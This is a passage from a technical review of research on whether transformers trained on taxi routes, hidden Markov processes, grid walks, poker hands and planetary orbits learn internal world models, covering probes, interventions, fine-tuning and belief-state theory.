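This arrangement may be a by-product of the order in which the network learns. At an early checkpoint of the smaller model, the exits were exactly right for 87% of intersections, but only 9% could be identified reliably. The network had apparently learned what kind of intersection the taxi was at before learning which one. Grouping similar intersections was an easy way to predict legal turns early on, and much of the grouping remained after the network had learned to tell the intersections apart.

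### Why the tests provoke these errors

The routes Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map were unlike the training data. They connected random pairs of intersections with a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 for training rides. The model had learned to take indirect routes, so it was often still far from its destination late in a ride. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 remaining made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these longer ones, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. The position signal was much weaker in these states, and interference grew with the length of the ride.

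An illegal turn occurred in 8.5% of the longer rides, although the current intersection was still readable 99% of the time. In about a quarter of the failures, the activations favoured a wrong intersection that overlapped with the true one. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the strongest, but several weaker ones together supported an illegal turn. In 29%, the signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection became the strongest. Most of the rest came from a state in which the network also tended to stop before reaching its destination.

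Beckmann and colleagues reproduced these failures in rides where the position had been correct by weakening the position signal and adding interference. They also added directions representing wrong intersections to correct rides. At the strongest setting, this made 48% of the turns illegal, and each illegal turn was legal at the intersection whose direction they had added. Adding random directions made 12% of turns illegal.

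The same mechanism affects the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was at most 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The failures therefore came mostly from errors later in the long continuations, not from a failure to recognise the shared intersection at the start.

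Even so, the model does not fully compress each history into a state. If it did, only the current intersection and the destination would matter. But Beckmann and colleagues also found that the position signal was weaker after less predictable routes, so the taxi's past can still affect how reliably the network uses a correctly represented position.

For a final test, they added the correct intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move.

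| Test | Without the added signal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A stronger or better-placed edit might do more. The experiment shows that a weak position signal is an important cause of all three problems, though perhaps not the only one.

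### What each side can still claim

The random-walk model still fails Vafa and colleagues' definition, which concerns outputs. By that definition, a model that produces illegal turns on long rides has not recovered Manhattan's street map, whatever its activations contain. The practical warning also stands, because a model with an accurate internal map can still give wrong directions if it represents its position on that map incorrectly.

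We can no longer infer that the model's internal map is as tangled as the reconstructed one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by a network's internals, and the model's representation of the current intersection fits their definition well. A simple function can read the intersection from the activations, and the teleportation edits show that the representation causally affects the model's output. The representation also appears to be learned, because the probe did so poorly on an untrained network, and emergent, because the legal next turns rarely identify one intersection among thousands. The internal map can be called faithful only with some allowance for error, since about one in nine of the street probes' answers was wrong.

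The two findings also matter for different uses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a sequence model could provide a city map that nobody had drawn. Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that much of the map can be read from the model's activations, but they used the real map to label those activations. Their method confirms a known map and would need changes to extract an unknown one. It is more immediately useful for diagnosis. If the map is mostly right and the position signal fails on long rides, the obvious remedy is to train on more long rides.

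### Routes that teach a map and routes that do not

The defence of the random-walk model does not extend to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
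| Accuracy of the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both the behavioural tests and the internal measurements show that the models trained on efficient routes have a poor map. Both models still have a working goal compass, which makes sense for networks trained to head for a destination. Size and total training do not explain the gap with the random-walk model. The model trained on noisy shortest paths was just as large and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, although it saw fewer distinct routes.

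Part of the gap depends on how one reads the position. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe identified the intersection with 92.3% accuracy, while comparison with average activations reached 53.9%. But the probe's directions were less effective for changing the network's behaviour. Teleporting with them worked in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages and 2.5% with no edit.

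*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on four-by-four grids. The squares had new names in every example, so the network had to work out the layout from the walk it was shown. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to give the shortest path between two squares after seeing a walk that visited all sixteen.

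To see when each network stopped depending on the list of directions, the researchers erased the activations for all past directions before a chosen layer. The network trained on random walks could not complete loops of four or more steps when they erased the activations in early layers, but it made no errors when they erased them at layer 8 of 12 or later. By then it had combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path network improved only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and it depended on the directions throughout. Further training with random walks as context helped it handle new cases but did not remove this dependence. The two networks also had different tasks, so the choice of routes may not fully explain the contrast.

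Baumgartner and colleagues found that the last layers of the random-walk network group squares by the moves they allow, with separate clusters for corners, edges and the centre. This resembles the affordance packing in the Manhattan model, but the random-walk network had to build a new map for each example.

Changing the training objective does little to make up for uninformative routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Manhattan shortest paths to predict several turns at once. In their best version, they also trained the network's internal forecasts to match the activations it computes when it reaches those later steps. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of routes that survived 1% detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. Precision on the distinction test fell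 from 0.357 to 0.285. Both compression scores are far below the 0.50 that ordinary next-token prediction achieved on random walks.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

A transformer has little direct incentive to summarise the past, because its attention heads can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an incentive. Let hₜ be the network's final-layer activations after token t. During training, a small second network receives only hₜ and the next token, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. The quantity to minimise is

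next-token error + λ₁ × (distance between predicted and actual hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ × (difference between the next-token predictions they give).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the additional terms matter. After training, the researchers discard the second network, and the transformer runs as usual.

For taxi rides, this means that the activations at one intersection, together with the turn, should be enough to predict the activations at the next. Teoh and colleagues prove that if hₜ perfectly predicts the next token, and hₜ and that token perfectly predict hₜ₊₁, then hₜ contains everything in the history that is relevant to predicting the future. This is because the two predictions can be repeated to the end of the sequence without going back to the history. Accurate next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that hₜ contains all this information, because the network can leave some of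 it at earlier positions and look it up later.

The networks trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, rather than the single pass Vafa and colleagues used. Compared with ordinary next-token training, next-latent prediction raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes from 97.0% to 98.7%. With 75% random detours, success rose from 85% to 95%. The effective number of dimensions of the final activations fell from 160.1 to 52.7. Training to predict several turns at once gave the same success with detours and almost as few dimensions (57.7), but its compression score was only 0.64. The clearest advantage of next-latent prediction was therefore in treating different histories as the same state.

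Beckmann and colleagues later tested two of these networks with the original benchmark code and found smaller gains in behaviour. Compression rose from 0.523 to 0.556, and success with adversarial detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. The internal differences were larger. Street probes were 94.8% accurate with next-latent training and 81.9% accurate without it. On long rides, a wrong intersection was the strongest at 0.24% of steps with next-latent training and 0.56% without it.

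Both networks also handled long rides and detours better than Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model, even though their residual streams were smaller, with 384 dimensions instead of 1,600. Their maps were not consistently better. Teleporting usually worked for 87% to 89% of intersections in the smaller networks, compared with 94.0% in the larger model. But on long rides, the larger model's activations pointed to a wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps, about three times as often as those of the smaller network with ordinary training. The smaller networks were trained on six times as many tokens, which may be why they used their maps more reliably.

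## Random processes: what good prediction requires a network to track

Researchers who looked for a board or a street map in a network had to guess how the network might store it. With a poor guess, such as labelling Othello discs as black and white, they could miss a representation that was there. If the training data come from a random process with known rules, researchers can calculate in advance what an ideal predictor would have to track after every symbol, then check whether the activations contain it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) says this approach complements behavioural tests such as those of Vafa and colleagues, which infer an unknown world model from what a network does.

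A list of moves determines the position on an Othello board, but the output of a random process may be compatible with several latent states. The best a predictor can then do is keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible state.

### Updating a belief by hand

A *hidden Markov process* has a latent state that can change at every step, and it emits a symbol each time. The probabilities of the next symbol and the next state depend only on the current state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three states:

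- In state A, it emits 0 and moves to B.
- In state B, it emits 1 and moves to C.
- In state C, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A.

Someone who knows these rules but starts watching at a random moment should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 0. A always emits 0, C does so half the time and B never does, so the probability of seeing a 0 was 1/3 from A plus 1/6 from C, or 1/2. Dividing each part by this total gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in A and is now in B, and 1/3 that it was in C and is now in A. If the next symbol is 1, the process must have been in B, since A never emits 1, so it is now in C.

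For any such process, let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x and moving from one to the other. After symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

| Symbols seen | Belief in A, B, C | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
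| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The best predictor needs nothing from the past except this belief. The probability of any future event F is

P(F | history) = Σ (belief in state s) × P(F | s),

because the earlier symbols add nothing once the state is known. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same future. The predictor can also update its belief from the new symbol alone, without going back to the old ones.

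To predict well, a network must track more than the odds of the next symbol. Those odds are even after both "0, 1" and "1, 0". If the next symbol is 0 in each case, the symbol after "0, 1, 0" is certain to be 0, and the symbol after "1, 0, 0" is certain to be 1. A predictor that had kept only the next-symbol odds could not tell these cases apart. Next-token prediction can therefore reward a network for keeping information that its next prediction doesn't need.

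This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which must carry everything forward in its activations. A transformer can look up earlier symbols, so it could discard the distinction at one position and recover it at the next. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that an optimal transformer holds the belief somewhere in its layers at every position.

### A fractal in the residual stream

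A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The process above produces only seven beliefs, because three symbols are always enough to determine the state. Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, whose symbols never determine the state with certainty. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5%. It then emits the new state's own symbol with 85% probability and each of the other symbols with 7.5%. Each symbol's update maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Repeated updates produce a fractal, a pattern with similar structure at ever finer scales.

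The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next symbol. They recorded its activations, a, for every possible input of up to ten symbols and used linear regression to find the W and c for which Wa + c came closest to the correct belief. The resulting two-dimensional plot for the last layer closely matched the predicted fractal.

The match improved gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

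However, the fractal alone does not show that the network tracks anything beyond the next symbol. In Mess3, the probability that a state's own symbol comes next is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that state. Anyone with the correct next-symbol probabilities can calculate the belief from them, so the belief fails the condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call "emergent".

A second process emits two random binary digits and then a third, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. It has five states and 36 possible beliefs about which one it is in. It gives a better test because many of those beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues could read the beliefs accurately from the activations of all layers combined, but not from any single layer. The distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between beliefs in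 the network's representation (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The network therefore represented beliefs differently even when it did not need to distinguish them to predict the next symbol.

Under the theory, the last layer can lose these distinctions because only the next-symbol odds matter there. The theory does not require the beliefs to be linearly readable at all. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linear readability is therefore a finding about trained networks, not a consequence of optimal prediction. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or whether it updates them as the formula does.

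### Walks on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) uses a process in which the belief useful for prediction looks like an ordinary map. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In one version it must end at the origin, and in another it must end four squares to the left or right of it. A third version requires it to end at the origin but blocks four squares. Every route that meets the conditions is equally likely.

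The position and the number of steps taken are all that matters for the rest of the walk. In the first version, let u = x + y and v = x − y, with τ steps remaining. A step changes u by Δu and v by Δv, each either +1 or −1, and its probability is

¼ (1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ).

At (3, 3) with 12 steps left, the walker goes left or down with probability 3/8 each and right or up with probability 1/8 each. At the origin, all four moves have probability 1/4 no matter how many steps remain, so predicting the next move there doesn't require knowing the time.

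Brenner and colleagues trained small transformers, with one or two layers, on the first eight moves of such walks. The networks predicted as well as possible. Immediately after the first attention block, linear probes could recover x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. In the reverse regression, these three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. So the networks had already discarded most of the irrelevant information, including the order of the moves, rather than just preserving their input.

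The attention head gave roughly equal weight to all moves so far, and each move contributed a vector. The vectors for left and right were opposite, as were those for up and down. One part of the average of these vectors gave the walker's displacement divided by t, and another part depended only on t.

The later layers turned these coordinates into probabilities for the next move. Before that step, well-trained networks for different versions had almost identical arrangements of activations (similarity 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Afterwards the arrangements differed much more. In the version with obstacles, the squares (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) all allow only a move up or down, with equal probability, yet the early activations still differed between them.

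By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, this map is hardly "learned", since x is just the number of moves right minus the number left, which a weighted sum of the input gives. The study is more informative about what networks keep and how they organise it. Brenner and colleagues also trained 60 recurrent networks. These predicted equally well, and linear probes could again read the coordinates from their activations. But the coordinates explained only part of those activations, which also mixed in other information. Both kinds of network had to track the walker to predict optimally, but this did not determine whether they would have a distinct layer that looks like a map.

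### Cards that the network cannot see

In the walks, the moves reveal the position exactly. Poker is closer to the original problem because players act on cards that their opponents can't see. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with GPT-2's design on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They removed some tokens from each record and trained the network to fill them in.

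They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was about 80% accurate and a nonlinear one about 98%. The player's own cards and the shared cards determine the rank, so this tests whether the network combines cards in the record, not whether it has beliefs about unseen ones.

For the second test, Kamel and colleagues masked every player's private cards except player one's and probed for that player's equity, the estimated chance of winning. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with equity estimates from simulations, so they explained roughly a third of the variation. The signal was strongest in the early layers and faded later, which Kamel and colleagues attribute to the network discarding information no longer useful for its prediction.

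Another explanation is that the probe computed much of the equity itself. A pair of aces is strong whatever the opponents hold, and a nonlinear probe could learn this from the cards alone. A control baseline on the raw cards or an untrained network would help separate the two explanations, but Kamel and colleagues report neither, and they did no interventions. Equity is also only one summary of a belief, since two quite different beliefs about the opponents' hands can give the same chance of winning.

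Their own theory suggests a stricter test. Since the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, a linear probe should be able to read equity from a network that stores the full belief linearly. But this network could not give each possibility its own direction, because its residual stream has only 768 dimensions and the five opponents' cards can be dealt in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ways before any shared cards appear. It would have to compress the belief, perhaps by tracking each opponent's likely hands separately.

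### What imperfect predictors drop or keep

Shai and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for board games and language. The theory identifies the distinctions an optimal predictor must preserve, but it is much less informative about which ones a limited network will lose first. Distinctions that rarely affect a prediction are likely candidates. For example, Chawla and colleagues' Othello network represented the DelFlank board poorly on lists of moves where that board was almost never relevant.

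Imperfect networks can still come close to the ideal belief. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered a language model through eight latent states as it wrote, then trained a second model on the resulting text. A linear probe recovered a noisier version of an optimal observer's beliefs from the second model. But much of this success came from recognising the current state. A control model that had seen the eight states just as often, but had not learned the transitions between them, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². That gap is a better measure of how much the second model had learned about the process than the probe's total score.

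*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted existing language models with the output of hidden Markov processes. Linear probes could read the beliefs, and interventions on them changed the predicted symbols. But the next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so an intervention may work only by changing the part of the belief that determines them, a limitation stated in the paper. A stronger test would replace one belief with another that has equal next-symbol odds, such as "0, 1" and "1, 0" in the earlier example, and look for an effect one symbol later.

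### What successful choices reveal

Theorems about agents support a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an agent that sees the current state, never randomises and is competent at every goal up to a certain length. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and a way to get from any state to any other.

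Suppose an action leads from state s to state s′ with probability 0.3, but we don't know this number. We let the agent choose between two goals that both involve trying the action ten times from s. One is to reach s′ at most r times, and the other is to reach it more than r times. An optimal agent picks "more than r" when r is 2, because that succeeds 62% of the time, and "at most r" when r is 3, because that succeeds 65% of the time. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is roughly 0.3, and more trials give a finer estimate.

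In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not show that the activations hold this model in readable form. An agent could store a separate answer for every value of r. None of the answers would contain the number 0.3, which the questioner gets by comparing them. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the model because they determine the agent's choices, but the information may be spread over runs with many different goals, with no simple function to extract it. A transition probability is also the same on every run, so the network can store it in its weights, and a probe that relies on differences between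 runs cannot detect it. The theorem does not show that the agent plans with the model either. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail the theorem's test, even though a probe might find the model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the state, and proves that one can still recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. After choosing between the two goals, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may succeed without knowing it. The result requires goals stated in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same can be optimal while knowing nothing about the states. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models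 in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of the observations, assuming one can repeatedly reset the environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects these theorems to beliefs by having an agent bet on future observations. In the three-state process, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/3 after a first symbol of 0, and 2/3 after a first symbol of 1. An agent that remembers the first symbol can win two thirds of its bets. If its memory is the same in both cases, it wins half on average, a quarter less than it could. More generally, if an event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another, an agent with the same memory after both loses, on average, at least a fraction 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the best possible success rate. An agent that performs well therefore cannot often have the same memory after two such histories.

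The bets reveal less about the exact probabilities. An agent should bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance, so even perfect betting may not identify its belief. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with known odds. The result also covers only the distinctions that the bets test. An agent that bets only on the next symbol loses nothing by treating "0, 1" and "1, 0" as the same. If it has to bet on the symbol after that, it can win 87.5% of the time by distinguishing them, but at most 62.5% if it doesn't.

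## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. That was enough to predict a planet's position, but it did not explain the ellipse or apply to anything except orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that acts between all masses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's explanation, or only a good way to continue curves.

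They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each sequence lists the coordinates of every body at intervals of either a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet doesn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

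In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion follows from its position and velocity relative to the star and from the two masses. The network receives only positions, so the velocities, masses and force are latent. The force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

### Teaching the network something new

Vafa and colleagues tested for this state by giving the trained network new tasks and watching how it learned them, rather than by looking in its activations. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's predictions about new cases depend on which rules it favours, its *inductive bias*. A network that organises its inputs by state should favour rules that depend on the state. The *inductive bias probe* tests for this by *fine-tuning* the network, training it further on a small data set. Unlike the probes in earlier sections,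 it changes the network's weights.

In a toy version, a walker starts on the left of two squares and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). We label the left square 0 and the right square 1, and give each learner two examples, the history "S" with label 0 and the history "R" with label 1. Then we ask for the labels of four new histories. The labels and the predictions in the table are invented.

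| Learner | "S, S" (left) | "R, L" (left) | "R, S" (right) | "S, R" (right) | Same-square pairs that agree | Different-square pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Checks for any R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The learner that checks for any R fits both examples perfectly, and only the new histories expose it. The last learner shows why the probe needs two scores, since constant answers always agree. In the real procedure, the researchers repeat this with many sets of random labels, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the network each time. They then average

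- R = the probability of equal predictions for two inputs in the same state, and
- D = the probability of different predictions for two inputs in different states,

and rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Orbits have continuous states, so the labels were weighted sums of the state's six numbers. Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network had the same inductive bias as the oracle, it should give similar predictions for inputs that the oracle treats alike. But the network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

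### Five formulas for one force

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. They used orbits from our solar system and gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle with access to the state did well by copying the forces from the two most similar labeled states, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that had the state.

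The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for one that is both short and accurate. They ran it on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

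The formulas don't justify the paper's conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so the formulas may differ only because the search was fitting noise. Three of the five have a cosine of a sine or cosine, which always lies between 0.54 and 1, so these formulas are little more than constants. The result does show that the predictions follow no simple law that the search could find.

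The comparison also favours the oracle, which receives the planet's mass directly. The force depends on that mass, but the mass of a planet much lighter than its star hardly affects the shape or timing of its orbit, so the positions contain little information about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the orbits. That network still did badly, and the search returned m₁/eʳ.

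### States that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two discrete worlds, Othello and a *lattice*, which is a longer version of the toy street with up to five squares. They tested five network designs, including transformers and LSTMs. The trained networks' top choice was always legal on the lattice and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned networks that started from random weights.

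| Network | Lattice, R | Lattice, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped the LSTM on the lattice. In Othello, the same training left the transformer's R unchanged and lowered its D. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

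Another experiment in the same paper, however, indicates that training on moves taught the network something useful about the board. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which colour has more discs. The transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. They scored 96.5% and 85.5% on deciding whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half. The probe may have missed what the network learned because the probe assigns an arbitrary label to each whole board. The fine-tuning tasks instead require adding up the contents of squares, which is easy for a network that represents the board square by square.

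The paper states that networks with better probe scores also did better on these tasks, and gives correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without their signs. The published scores imply the opposite. For the task about discs on the edge, they give a correlation of -0.96 between probe score and accuracy, which matches the reported 0.96 in size but is negative. One untrained network has by far the best combined probe score and the worst accuracy, but the correlation is still negative when that network is left out. A better probe score therefore does not predict that a network will adapt better to such tasks.

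The finding about which states the networks confuse is more solid. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the Othello board and found that even the wrong boards often allowed exactly the right next moves. They then calculated D separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, D was 0.46 for pairs with the same moves and 0.63 for the others. On the lattice, where all the squares between the two ends allow the same moves, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. D was lower for pairs with the same moves in all five designs and both worlds. The networks tended to group states by what could come next, much as the Manhattan network grouped intersections, which made some of its errors harmless.

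*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* traces this tendency to the training signal. At any point in an Othello game, some squares affect the next legal moves and others do not. Linear probes read the squares that matter more accurately, and the gap grows in later layers. To explain it, the researchers split every weight adjustment during training into three parts:

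- The direct part improves the next prediction. It strengthened the representation of squares that mattered, but had no clear effect on the others.
- Another part improves later predictions, which can look back at the current position's activations.
- The rest comes from other positions. The network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns about a square when the square matters carries over to moves when it doesn't.

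The last two parts also strengthened the representation of squares that did not matter for the next move. The network therefore learns the whole board, but it learns those squares less reliably.

### The force before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a network to find out what it represents can destroy that representation. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment, but froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to its activations to predict the force. They compared the predicted forces with the true ones on 50 test sets unlike the training data.

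| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning drastically changed the activations in the deeper layers. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues argue that the network could replace general quantities with shortcuts because the fine-tuning data was narrow, with the same mass for every star.

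That can explain the result of fine-tuning on our solar system, which has one star. But the network also failed to learn the law in Vafa and colleagues' larger experiment, which used thousands of systems with different stars. The linear probe seems to have had more varied training data than the fine-tuned network, so the table does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

The frozen network did not yield Newton's law exactly either. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and the inverse-square part included neither mass. On the real solar system, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 for Venus, and the size of the force was off by about 70% for Uranus. Internò and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses the force to predict positions.

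Their work on simulated supernovae shows the opposite danger. The networks predicted poorly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. But full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because it taught the networks the answer. Fine-tuning results, good or bad, therefore don't prove whether a network represented a quantity beforehand.

### Ellipses or forces

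Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected that the network represented distances badly, which would make it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance, such as gravity. The coordinates are rounded to 7,000 tokens, and each token starts with a random vector, so the vectors don't initially show which values are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' released network, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates and placed the points of a circular orbit in four fuzzy clumps.

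In small experiments with a one-dimensional wave, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of possible tokens and D is the number of training tokens. Halving V cuts the unexplained share by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling D cuts it by about 2.2. The benefit of more data shrank at larger scales, so a bigger data set might not have fixed the problem.

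They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, which removes the problem but lets small errors build up when the network generates an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size.

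Finally, they varied how many past positions the network received. Predicting the orbit with Newton's laws requires only two, since two successive positions give the velocity. With a hundred, a network can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it.

| Quantity read by a linear probe | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

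Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

These labels are neater than the evidence. Both quantities were fairly readable in both networks, and Liu and colleagues did not test which one either network uses. With short time steps, the acceleration is roughly

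(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)².

A network that keeps its two inputs and predicts the next position therefore contains an approximation of the force that a weighted sum can recover, whether or not the network calculated the force. The approximation is poor when a planet swings close to the sun between two readings, so it probably does not account for all of the 0.999. A better test would be to replace the represented force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly. The data were also simpler than the original, with one planet per system and the same star in every system.

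### Better training and partial reuse

Changes to the original training can also affect what a network later learns from force labels. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers on tokenised orbits of single planets, then fine-tuned all their weights on 25 force labels per orbit. With ordinary next-token training, the cosine between the predicted and true force directions averaged 0.337. The best of nine versions reached 0.544. That version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved.

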